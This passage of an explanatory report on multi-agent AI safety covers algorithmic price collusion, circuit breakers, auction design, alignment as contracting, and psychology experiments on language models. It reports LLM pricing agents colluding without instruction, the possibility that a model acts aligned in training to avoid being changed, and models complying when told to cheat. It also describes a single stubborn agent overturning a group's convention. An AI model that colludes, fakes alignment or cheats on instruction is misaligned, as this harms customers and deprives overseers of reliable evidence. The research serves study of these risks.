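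This last finding is the most damaging, because a punishment that leaves cheating profitable does not deter an optimiser. Punishing price rises is strange, but a strategy can consistently punish every departure from an agreed price. The calculation assumes, though, that the cheater knows its rival's whole table and that the rival has stopped learning. A real seller would have to find a profitable way to cheat by experiment, and might lose money while doing so. Calvano and colleagues had also reported that about half of their sessions were at an equilibrium, not all of them.

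High prices can arise without punishment in other ways. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) gives conditions under which Q-learning firms keep choosing the high price whatever their rivals have done. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) describes spontaneous coupling, in which the two programs' learning becomes statistically linked. If both happen to try low prices at the same times, for example, neither learns how much it would gain by undercutting alone.

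Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects the remedy. A regulator who thinks the threat of punishment keeps prices high would look for retaliation in a program's behaviour, and might find it even where it deters nothing. If the high prices depend on two particular programs having learned together, replacing one of them should bring prices down. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different runs, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. The drop might be temporary if the programs keep learning. In an earlier test of this kind by Calvano and colleagues, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the programs continued to learn.

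### German petrol stations

A simulation can't show that any of this happens in real markets. The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins, the difference between their fuel's price and its cost to them.

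The researchers had no list of the stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in four measures of how each station set its prices: the number of price changes per day, the speed of reaction to competitors, the response to crude oil prices, and the response to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

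Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they expect better business. To deal with this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy for head office's support, and estimated the effect from the adoption that this support explained. Two of the researchers give the results in an article with the same title: according to Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with markets where none did. (Readers may come across the figures of 9% and 28%, which Hammond and colleagues quote from a superseded 2020 draft.)

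The rise in margins fits weaker competition much better than it fits better demand forecasting. If the software raised margins by predicting when drivers will pay more, stations without local competitors would gain too, but the published study found no rise in their margins. In small markets, margins rose only when every station had adopted the software. Stations in fully automated markets also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no quicker to follow a price rise.

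The study does not establish how the software did it. Nobody outside the companies knows which programs the stations used, or whether neighbouring stations bought the same one. If they did, the supplier could be passing information between them. Tenants allege that this happened between landlords in more than 20 American lawsuits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence that any station or supplier broke the law.

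The stations also can't have learned the way Calvano's programs did. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), German stations changed prices about once an hour, while Calvano's programs needed about a million periods to settle, which would take 114 years at that rate. The objection that learning takes too long has since become weaker. In the same paper, programs using a more advanced learning method reached collusive prices much faster in some runs, with each program responding optimally to the other. Suppliers also train their software on past data before anyone uses it.

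Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, found a different result in Sweden, using detailed records of which station used which software from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI, and their margins were on average somewhat lower with it, although they charged relatively more in the afternoon rush. The two results are compatible, because the German effect appears only where all the local competitors adopt, and a handful of stations across a country will rarely compete with one another. But the Swedish result means we can't assume that AI pricing software raises prices wherever it is installed.

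### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of slow learning because they come to the market already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They did not hint at collusion or reveal that the competitor was also an AI system.

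The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, and the second mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, the agents given the first set also confirmed that cutting prices sells more, so the difference came from what the instructions emphasised.

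Fish and colleagues also tested why the agents behaved as they did, using a method that would be impossible with human managers. They returned each run to an early period, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it continue. The agents then set substantially higher prices. Planning to avoid price wars is therefore one cause of the high prices, but it is unlikely to be the only one, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war. The main results held with GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model.

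Language models have also colluded without setting prices directly. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents acting as firms chose how much of several products to make and divided the products between themselves.

Most of these experiments pair an agent with a near-copy of itself, which real firms have no particular reason to do. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one difference between the agents at a time, using DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. In the table, a patient agent is told to maximise profit over a long period, and a short-sighted one considers only the present.

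| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with full price data, one with less | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

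Several kinds of variety weaken collusion, but a difference in ability has little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The jump to 36% with three sellers suggests that adding a competitor does not always help. If many firms rent the same model and give it the same market data, they may lose the variety that currently protects their customers.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) used a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most of the standard learning programs they tried drove prices down to roughly cost, but language models didn't always do so. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods moved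 towards the competitive price. These arrangements differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters most. But a shop owner could choose either one for ordinary reasons such as cost, without thinking about competition.

Regulators have trouble applying competition law to these agents, because in most countries it prohibits agreements between sellers and the agents never make one. Clark and Ershov discuss the proposal that authorities should instead ban particular pricing rules, since a program's rules, unlike a manager's intentions, are in its code. That works for a program with readable rules, but a language model's pricing rule appears nowhere in its code and depends on a phrase in the instructions or on how much history the agent sees. Clark and Ershov also suggest testing the whole system in simulated markets before a firm uses it, which looks more promising. The tests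 would have to include the competitors the agent is likely to meet.

### The Flash Crash and circuit breakers

Automated traders can also do harm quickly. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators traced the start to a program selling a large quantity of futures contracts, which are agreements to trade at a set price later. The program sold in proportion to trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to each other, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. No one designed this feedback loop, which depended on both kinds of program interacting.

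The futures exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. This kind of safeguard, called a circuit breaker, pauses a market when prices move too far or too fast. It interrupts the loop, giving buyers time to return and people time to check what is happening. American stock exchanges also halt all trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls by 7% in a day. In 2010 the thresholds were higher, and the index never reached them. Regulators have since added limits for individual shares.

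A circuit breaker for AI agents works without anyone knowing the agents' goals or how they reason. However, someone must decide in advance what counts as abnormal. A breaker would have stopped two programs from raising a textbook's price to $24 million, but it would not stop two sellers from keeping their prices steadily 20% too high.

### What an auction can secure

A circuit breaker limits the damage after something has gone wrong, whereas mechanism design aims to give agents an incentive to behave well. Its standard example is the second-price auction. Suppose the owner of a computing cluster sells one night's use of it, and each agent submits a sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Three agents take part, and the night is worth 10, 8 and 5 to their principals.

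If each agent bids its true value, the first wins, pays 8 and gains 2 for its principal. No agent can do better by lying, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not what it pays. If the first agent bid 7 to save money, it would lose a night worth 10 that it could have bought for 8. If the third agent bid 12, it would win and pay 10 for something worth 5. Truthful bidding is the best choice whatever the others do, so an agent does not have to predict their bids. This is a much stronger property than ordinary equilibrium. The night also goes to the group that values it most, although the seller knew nobody's value beforehand.

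| What happens | Bids | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone bids truthfully | 10, 8, 5 | 8 |
| The top two agents collude | 10, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The seller plants a false bid | 10, 9.5, 8, 5 | 9.5 |

If the top two agents collude, the second stays out, the price falls to 5, and they can share the 3 they save. To cheat on the deal and win the cluster for the night, the second agent would have to outbid the first and pay 10 for something it values at 8. So the rule that makes honest bidding safe for an agent acting alone also makes cheating on the cartel unprofitable. The seller could limit the loss by refusing bids below 7, but then the cluster would go unused on nights when no agent values it at 7 or more. Fish and colleagues found that language models did collude in auctions, though of a type in which the winner pays its own bid.

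The seller can cheat too. It can raise the price from 8 to 9.5 by planting a false bid of 9.5. This is risky if the seller can't see the real bids, because a false bid of 10.5 would win and leave the cluster unsold. But a seller who can see them can always plant a bid just below the highest. The winner then pays almost exactly what it bid. An agent that expects this should bid less than its true value, so the auction no longer has the advantage of encouraging truthful bids.

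The theorem about truthful bidding is still true in both cases, but it assumes that bidders act separately and that every bid comes from a real buyer. No price rule can make those assumptions hold, so someone has to detect the collusion and check identities. This matters more when anyone can create a thousand bidding agents in a minute.

Neither problem is as serious when one organisation runs all the agents. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a system at Harvard in which agents bid virtual money for the right to carry out the next step of a task, and earn money if their work helps complete it. The agents divide the work among themselves without a central controller, and their earnings show which are useful.

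### Alignment as a contract

The auction also depends on each agent bidding what the night is worth to its principal. Getting an agent to do so is a version of the principal-agent problem, which economists have studied for decades in employees, managers and suppliers. A principal delegates work to an agent whose interests differ from its own and whom it can't watch all the time. The usual remedy is to tie the agent's pay to results, but results are usually only partly measurable. If a factory pays workers by the number of parts they make, they will make many parts, some of them badly, and the stronger the incentive, the more they will neglect whatever isn't counted. A developer who trains an AI system on a measurable reward runs the same risk.

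More careful measurement helps only so far, because no contract can cover every situation. In 2018, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield applied this idea to AI, likening the reward a developer specifies to an incomplete contract. If a removal worker finds a vase in the way, he walks round it, although his contract does not mention vases. He knows what employers expect, and in a dispute a court would fill the gap in the same way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has none of this background and may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers build AI systems that can fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on norms and law.

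Today's language models know far more about vases and employers than the systems of 2018 did, so the analogy with incomplete contracts has lost some force for single agents. It still describes organisations of agents well. When managing agents in the experiments by Shen and colleagues split up a task, each piece was a new, less complete contract that left out the ethical constraints.

An important limit of the analogy is that an employer has to take a worker's preferences as they are, while a developer can change an AI system's preferences by training it. But as AISI points out in its economics agenda, a system that detects it is in training may act as though it already had the preferences its developer wants, to avoid being changed. The developer then learns less from the system's good behaviour than an employer would from a worker's.

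### Rules for agents with unknown abilities

Contract designers normally assume that the principal knows what the agent can do. AISI asks for rules that still work when the principal doesn't know this, an approach called robust mechanism design. Its starting point is a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll.

A principal knows one action the agent could take, which produces 100 and costs the agent 25 in effort. The principal offers the agent half of whatever it produces, so the known action would give the agent 50 − 25 = 25. The agent may have other options unknown to the principal, but it will choose one only if it gains at least 25 after effort. Since the cost of effort can't be negative, the agent's half of the output must be at least 25 on average. The principal gets the other half, so it also receives at least 25 on average, whatever other options the agent has. Carroll proved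 that sharing the output in a fixed proportion gives the principal the best possible guarantee of this kind.

The guarantee holds only if no action could severely harm the principal. Suppose the agent finds a gamble that takes no effort and has a 60% chance of producing 200 and a 40% chance of destroying 1,000. The agent gets half the gains but can't pay for the losses. It expects 0.6 × 100 = 60, which is more than 25, so it gambles. The principal expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 1,000 = −340. AISI doesn't want to rule out such actions for advanced AI, so it asks for the best rule when a principal must balance the risk of harm against the agent's usefulness. There is no general answer yet.

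One idea on the agenda is to train agents to care only about the near future, so that they have no reason to gather power for later use. In pricing experiments, Keppo's short-sighted agents did not collude at all, but an agent that ignores next year is also a poor choice for planning. Short-sightedness also does not always prevent high prices. Calvano and colleagues cite an older experiment in which Q-learning firms with no memory and no concern for the future restricted their output even more than far-sighted ones, apparently because they had learned badly.

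### Designing a whole economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of thinking to whole markets of agents. They use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether somebody designed them or they grew unplanned, and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside affect the human economy and vice versa. Without intervention, they expect a large, permeable economy that nobody designed, in which something like the Flash Crash could spread to ordinary businesses and households.

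One proposal for containing a crisis is to partly separate agents' markets from the rest of the economy, for instance by giving agents their own currency. Regulators could then monitor or limit its conversion into ordinary money. The separation can't be complete, because agents need some access to the outside world to do things like book a hotel or buy electricity. No single company or government controls how separate the markets are overall. Each firm gains by connecting its own agents to as much as possible, so maintaining the separation is itself a cooperation problem.

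An agent currency could also help settle conflicts between users. In an example from Tomašev and colleagues, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. One gives way and receives currency from the other, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more. Unlike a first-come, first-served rule, the price can show whose need is greater, but only if the users have similar amounts to spend. The proposal therefore requires deciding how to distribute the currency, which is a political question as much as an economic one. Unequal assistants would add to the problem. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable models negotiate better deals for their users, and they expect the gap to grow if assistants negotiate thousands of times a day.

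They also propose "mission economies", which are markets whose incentives direct agents towards a shared public goal, and credentials that let an agent prove facts about itself to strangers. No experiments yet support these proposals. The pricing studies suggest that small details, such as whether agents see each other's past prices, could determine whether these markets work.

### Can an AI agent be a party to a contract?

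A sceptic can object that all these tools assume agents with stable preferences and something to lose, and that AI agents have neither. Language models change their choices with the wording of a prompt, but even a second-price auction needs bidders who place a definite value on the item. Language models also own nothing, so a court can't fine them, and a threat to shut one down means little if its owner can start another copy.

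One reply is that the incentives should act on the principal. A firm that uses a pricing agent has stable interests, a bank account and a legal identity, and it can choose a different agent if this one gets it into trouble. Courts already hold employers responsible for much of what their employees do. American prosecutors seem to agree. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, who told antitrust lawyers in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." This reply is convincing where the principal is known and could have prevented the harm, but less so when the agent's owner is anonymous, or when two firms' agents cause harm by interacting in a way neither firm could have foreseen.

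A platform can deal with some anonymous owners by requiring a deposit before an agent trades and keeping it if the agent breaks the rules. This can work even if the agent doesn't care about the money, as long as its owner does. But deposits can't cover every loss. In the gamble example, the deposit would have to be close to 1,000 to protect the principal fully, and few owners would lock up that much for a job that produces 100.

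Experiments can partly test the objection about preferences. Before their main tests, Keppo and colleagues checked that their agents found both the monopoly price and the competitive equilibrium to within 5%, and that agents told to be more patient charged more. So in a narrow task with a clear goal, a language model can behave much as a textbook firm would. Fish and colleagues' agents also had a clear goal, but changing the emphasis of their instructions changed prices a lot. A designer can rely on incentives to push such agents in roughly the right direction, but not to predict how they will end up behaving.

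When the possible loss is larger than anyone could pay, or the agent's response to incentives is too uncertain, restricting what the agent can do is safer than relying on incentives. A spending limit or a pause in trading works just as well on an agent that has no preferences. These restrictions also block some useful actions, and someone has to enforce them against agents and owners who would profit from evading them.

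## Psychology and the behaviour of agents and their users

Theory alone can't show how a given agent will respond to incentives. Psychologists settle questions like this with experiments in which they change one feature of a situation, keep the rest the same, and compare what people do. If two explanations fit the same behaviour, psychologists look for a situation where the two predict different behaviour. Researchers now run such experiments on single language models, groups of models, and the people who assign them tasks.

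Models are convenient subjects because a researcher can put the same model in the same situation thousands of times without it remembering earlier attempts. But psychologists designed their tests for people, and a model may give the same answer as a person for a different reason.

### One model and one partner

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play 1,224 games of ten rounds each, against one another and against copies of themselves. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, earning 85% of the highest score it could have got. But it did badly in a game where two players each choose between football and ballet. If they choose the same outing, the player who prefers it gets 10 and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, both get 0.

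People who play this game repeatedly often take turns, which gives each of them 8.5 a round on average. But when GPT-4's partner was a simple program that alternated between the two outings, GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so the two matched in only half the rounds and GPT-4 averaged 5.

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had recognised the pattern by asking it to predict the program's next move. It predicted correctly from the fifth round onwards, and from the third round when it was watching two other players. So GPT-4 could predict the pattern but didn't act on it. A small change to the prompt largely fixed this. When GPT-4 had to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it started taking turns from the fifth round.

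In a further experiment, 195 people played against GPT-4, knowing only that their partner might be a person or a program. The fix also helped them in the football-or-ballet game, where those who played the version that predicted first scored 0.74 points more per round than those who played the ordinary version. In the prisoner's dilemma the difference was 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance.

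GPT-4's play in the prisoner's dilemma is harder to interpret. If its partner defected in the first round and then cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Akata and colleagues call this unforgiving, but it also earned GPT-4 10 points a round instead of 8, because the partner kept cooperating. A player that cared only about points would do the same, but it would also exploit a partner that always cooperated. GPT-4 cooperated with that partner for all ten rounds, scoring 80 points when it could have scored 100. It didn't defect even in the last round, when the partner could no longer punish it. Its behaviour looks more like a habit of retaliating than a calculation. The habit was also easy to change, since GPT-4 began to cooperate again once the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

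These models are now several generations old. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested later ones in a repeated football-or-ballet game. By the end, two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. The problem hasn't gone away, since the still newer models in GT-HarmBench often missed the best outcome in one-off games of this type. But it depends on the model and the conditions, so it shouldn't be cited as a fact about language models in general.

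### Moral advice that depends on the order of the arguments

A researcher can judge play in a game by its score, but moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's advice stays the same when only irrelevant details change. The researchers used 200 dilemmas, each with one argument for an action and one against. In one, somebody with a small budget is buying supplies for a charity event and notices that the cheap goods come from sweatshops. A simulated user described each dilemma to the model, gave the two arguments and asked what to do.

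The researchers ran 48,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rated each reply from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). Its ratings exactly matched those of human raters for 86% of a sample of replies, and the human raters matched each other for 94%.

| What changed | What a consistent adviser would do | What the models did |
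|---|---|---|
| The user added small talk, for instance about the weather | Keep the same advice | Moved by less than 0.03 on average |
| The user added a new fact that counted against the advice | Reconsider | Moved by up to 0.66 on average in everyday dilemmas |
| The user said which action he or she favoured | Keep the same advice | GPT and Gemini moved 0.04 to 0.13 towards the user; Claude showed no significant shift |
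| The two arguments came in the opposite order | Keep the same advice | Switched between recommending and opposing the action in 13% to 22% of cases |
| The arguments came in two messages instead of one | Keep the same advice | Switched in 10% to 24% of cases |

(The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026), which describes a project that one of the paper's authors co-leads, gives the range for order as 0 to 22%, but the paper itself reports 13% to 22%.)

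The order of the two arguments had no significant effect on average when both arrived in one message. When they arrived in separate messages, all four models gave more weight to the later one. An agent in a team receives other agents' messages in whatever order those agents finish, so two teams with the same facts could reach opposite decisions. This is an extrapolation, because Tennant and colleagues tested only advice to a user, but they cite other work that found severe order effects when several models deliberate together.

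The 13% to 22% should be treated with some caution. The models can give different answers to the same prompt, and because of the cost the researchers did not repeat the conversations to measure how often this happens, so some of the switches may be noise. But noise can't explain why the models so consistently favoured the later argument. Order may also be somewhat relevant. A user who mentions the sweatshops only after hearing the first reply may be hinting that they matter more, and Tennant and colleagues acknowledge that order can carry such a hint. People are also sensitive to order, and because the experiment had no human participants, it can't show whether the models are worse.

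Consistency is also a limited standard. In dilemmas about risky actions by AI systems, Claude's answers hardly changed when the user gave a new reason to take the action, but they did change when the new reason was against it. This could be stubbornness or sensible caution, and the method was designed not to measure which answers are right.

### Groups that develop preferences of their own

Each of these experiments can be done with one model at a time. The stronger claim for multi-agent safety is that groups do things that nobody could discover by studying their members individually. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; journal version 2025) provides the clearest experimental evidence for this claim.

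The researchers used a game that earlier researchers had tested on people. Two agents, picked at random from a population of 24, each name a letter from a list of ten. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if not, each loses 50. The researchers then repeat the game with another random pair. Each agent remembers its last five encounters and isn't told that it belongs to a population. The list is shuffled every time so that agents don't favour a letter just because it comes first.

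Populations of each of the four models tested settled on a single letter. Three of the four converged within about 15 rounds, and populations of 200 agents also converged. These conventions formed even though each agent was only trying to match its current partner.

Some letters won far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the populations always settled on A, because agents with no experience already preferred it. But populations also favoured certain letters when the individual agents had no measurable preference. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happens in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 first moves, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. By the third encounter, they chose it about 56% of the time.

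The difference came from how the agents reacted to experience. After failing to match twice, first by playing Q against M and then M against Q, an agent returned to Q 45% of the time. With the letters swapped, it returned to M 85% of the time. An unbiased agent would return at the same rate in both cases. As the agents gained experience, they met M more often, matched on it more often and stuck with it, until every agent used it.

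A safety test in which one agent chose with no past encounters would have missed this. Testing a single agent with every possible history would have revealed it, and that is feasible with two letters and two past encounters. With ten letters and five encounters, each encounter has 100 possible combinations, so there are ten billion histories. For anything as complicated as a real job, running the group is the only practical way to find out how it behaves.

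Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few stubborn agents could overturn a convention. They let a population agree on one letter, then added agents that always used the other. In a similar experiment with people, a minority of about 25% was enough. Among the models, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. In Llama 3.1 populations, a consensus on the letter Q collapsed without any stubborn agents. The results aren't strictly comparable across models, because the agents in the 2% case also had a shorter memory. Even so, the range is too wide for the human figure to be of use as a safety margin. An attacker who controlled one agent might change what a whole population does, much as criminals use social engineering to manipulate people.

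The convention in these experiments is only which letter to say, and it remains to be shown that groups drift in the same way on conventions that matter, such as whom to trust or when to report a problem. The prompt may also have made agreement easier by having each agent predict a player's next move as if from outside the game. In Akata's experiments, GPT-4 was better at spotting a pattern as an observer than as a player.

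### Conformity and inherited strategies

Following the group makes sense when any shared choice will do, but not when a question has a right answer and the group has got it wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud, and about a third of their answers followed the actors. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) adapted the idea to language models, comparing a model's answers to reasoning questions when it worked alone with its answers after it saw those of several other agents. In one condition, the other agents were right in earlier rounds and then all gave the same wrong answer. The models gave up some correct answers to agree with the group, and the number of rounds and the size of the majority affected how often they did so.

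A model may have a good reason to conform. If five colleagues with a perfect record disagree with me, I should probably doubt myself. But five copies of one model are much weaker evidence than five independent colleagues, since they are likely to make the same mistake. A team of agents that checks its work by majority vote may be counting one opinion five times. Weng and colleagues reduced conformity by changing the model's assigned character and by asking it to reconsider its answer, but an agent that never gives way to its colleagues would be no better than one that conforms too easily.

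Conventions and conformity both concern agents that exist at the same time. Over longer periods, developers and users keep the agents that do well and replace the rest. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) simulated this with the donor game, in which one player decides how much to give to another, who receives more than the donor gives up. The recipient can't return the favour directly, so giving benefits the donor only if it earns a good reputation with others. After each generation, the highest-scoring half of the agents survived. New agents replaced the others and wrote strategies after reading advice from the survivors.

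Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those running on GPT-4o, and didn't reliably rise among those running on Gemini 1.5. All three models date from 2024, and each population contained only one of them, so the result is mainly of historical interest. It did show that agents that behave similarly when they first interact can form societies with very different levels of cooperation.

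It is less clear that selection caused the change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that a model asked to write a new strategy may tend to write a more generous one than it has just read. Cooperation would then rise across generations even if the survivors were chosen at random. The later study therefore includes a comparison population with no selection. It also hides the market's rules from its agents, so they can't reason their way to a good strategy and only selection can favour one. Biologists have long used such comparisons to distinguish selection from drift.

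Vallinder and Hughes note that rising cooperation isn't always good, since it can mean collusion. Similarly, the Centre for Human Progress points out that in human societies, the punishments that sustain cooperation can also sustain harmful customs. A norm's survival is no evidence that it is good, so the project the Centre describes will judge the norms that agents settle on against explicit standards of fairness.

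### People who delegate

Agents act for people, and people may behave differently when an agent stands between them and the consequences. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called for social scientists to work on AI safety because so much of it depends on human behaviour.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it, earning more for higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they made the reports themselves. Others had a machine report for them. About 75% of people were honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as what to report after rolling a 3, but only 12% to 16% were honest when they could set a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit.

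The natural explanation seems to be that someone who writes "report a 6 whenever I roll a 3" has to spell out the lie, while someone who moves a dial towards profit gets the same money without doing so. This is troubling because agents are convenient when people can give them a general goal. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied had such a goal and colluded without being told to. If the law holds owners responsible only for explicit instructions to cheat, owners have a reason to keep their instructions vague.

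Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. People did not consistently ask models to cheat more than they asked other people to. But most human agents refused when told to cheat as much as possible, while the models usually complied. Warnings in the prompt reduced the models' cheating, especially when they prohibited the specific kind of cheating, but rarely stopped it. Many organisations rely, without having planned to, on employees refusing to do certain things. An organisation that replaces those employees with obedient agents loses that protection, even if the agents are perfectly aligned in the narrow sense of doing what they are told.

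Delegating decisions to AI also affects how other people behave. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment in which people played two-player economic games, and in some of them ChatGPT took over the partner's decision. People were then less fair, less trusting, less trustworthy and less cooperative, and they coordinated less well. A person would still have felt the consequences, so indifference to a machine's score doesn't fully explain the result. The finding also limits the gains we can expect from better agents. Akata's participants did better with the improved GPT-4, but they didn't know they were playing against a model, and more of them thought the improved version was human. Labelling agents as AI might undo some of the gain.

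### Do the tests measure the same thing in a model?

Each of these experiments borrows a test and some vocabulary from research on people, such as "selfish", "unforgiving" or "conformist". For people, such words summarise a lot of evidence that someone who behaves one way in a test will behave similarly elsewhere, but nobody has much such evidence for models. Akata's human players also earned a cent for every point, while the points were worth nothing to GPT-4. Calling GPT-4 selfish describes its choices in the game, and leaves open whether it has interests of its own and whether it would put them first in any other setting.

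A model's yes-or-no answers to moral questions can reflect a habit of answering rather than a moral judgement. Suppose a model says no when asked whether to report a colleague, and also says no when asked whether to keep quiet. Several studies have reported shifts of this kind, which seem to show contradictory moral views, but the model may be biased towards the word "no" or towards whichever answer comes second. Huang (2026) reaches that conclusion about the bias in *The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording*.

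*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) found that models identify largely the same morally relevant features of a case after irrelevant changes to the text. This suggests that the instability arises later, when models weigh those features against each other, such as the sweatshops against the charity. That would be a narrower problem than failing to identify what matters, and perhaps easier to fix.

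Models' training data may also include the tests. Books and websites have discussed the prisoner's dilemma for decades, and a model that cooperates may be repeating text about the game. Tennant and colleagues used dilemmas that had been public for up to two years, but they reply that they measured whether answers change, not whether they are correct. This is a good reply, and prior exposure would tend to make the models look steadier than they are, because a memorised answer should be the same whatever the order of the arguments. The models might change their answers more often on new dilemmas.

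Some results hold up better than others when the prompt changes. Akata and colleagues renamed the options, shuffled them, replaced points with dollars or coins and wrapped the games in new stories, and GPT-4 still played stubbornly and unforgivingly in almost every version. Moral judgements seem to change more easily. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) collected 129,156 judgements from four models. Superficial edits to the text reversed 7.5% of them, while telling the story from another person's point of view reversed 24.3%. Changing the procedure for asking the question had the largest effect. Tennant and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes to formatting alone reversed up to 98% of judgements.

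Results that hold under a new prompt may not hold for a new model. Akata and colleagues submitted their paper in December 2023, and by the time it was accepted 15 months later, developers had released several better models. Unlike psychologists, researchers who study models cannot assume that their subjects will be much the same next year, so they have to treat each finding as provisional and make their experiments easy to repeat on new models.

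### Better experiments

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question many times and in many ways. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) samples each of 22 models 60 times per scenario, varying the form of the question and the order of the options, and compares the results with people's answers. Repetition separates real effects of wording from noise, which Tennant's design could not fully do. It also lets researchers report, for example, that a model recommends buying the sweatshop goods in 70% of versions, and which versions change its recommendation, rather than reporting a single answer.

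Another remedy is preregistration, which means publishing the hypothesis and the planned analysis before collecting data. Psychologists adopted it after discovering that many well-known findings disappeared when others repeated the experiments. Research on models needs it at least as much, because trying another prompt costs a few cents and someone who tries fifty will probably find one that produces a striking effect. Dvorak and colleagues preregistered their experiment on people. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) went further in one respect. After its models reproduced the overall pattern of human play in existing games, the researchers preregistered predictions for versions that no one had yet played. This is a much harder test than matching published data, which the models might have seen in training.

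New tasks help with both memorised answers and borrowed concepts. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests whether a model's preferences are transitive. A model that puts honesty above loyalty and loyalty above obedience, for example, should also put honesty above obedience. A model can fail this test whatever its values are, and no published answer key can help it pass. The study also presents each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option isn't mistaken for a preference. The Centre for Human Progress plans instead to test agents in larger, more lifelike simulations. These should be more informative about real deployments, but with more happening at once, it becomes harder to tell what caused a result. The bias in Ashery's experiment could be traced to its source because the letters were artificial.

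Comparing models with people remains the hardest part to get right. Researchers have not settled whether order and wording affect models more than they affect people, which matters to anyone deciding whether to hand a decision from a person to a model or the reverse. The comparison also depends on which people are studied. The Centre cites a study of 15 populations, ranging from Hadza foragers to wage workers in Missouri, in which people in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish an unfair offer. Akata's participants were fluent English speakers from an online recruitment site, with an average age of 27. A model that plays as they do matches one group of people, which may not include the model's users.

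## Cybersecurity and hostile or compromised agents

A psychologist who gives a model the same test a thousand times usually wants to know how it tends to behave. A security engineer cares more about the one time it behaves differently, because an attacker may be able to trigger that behavior deliberately.

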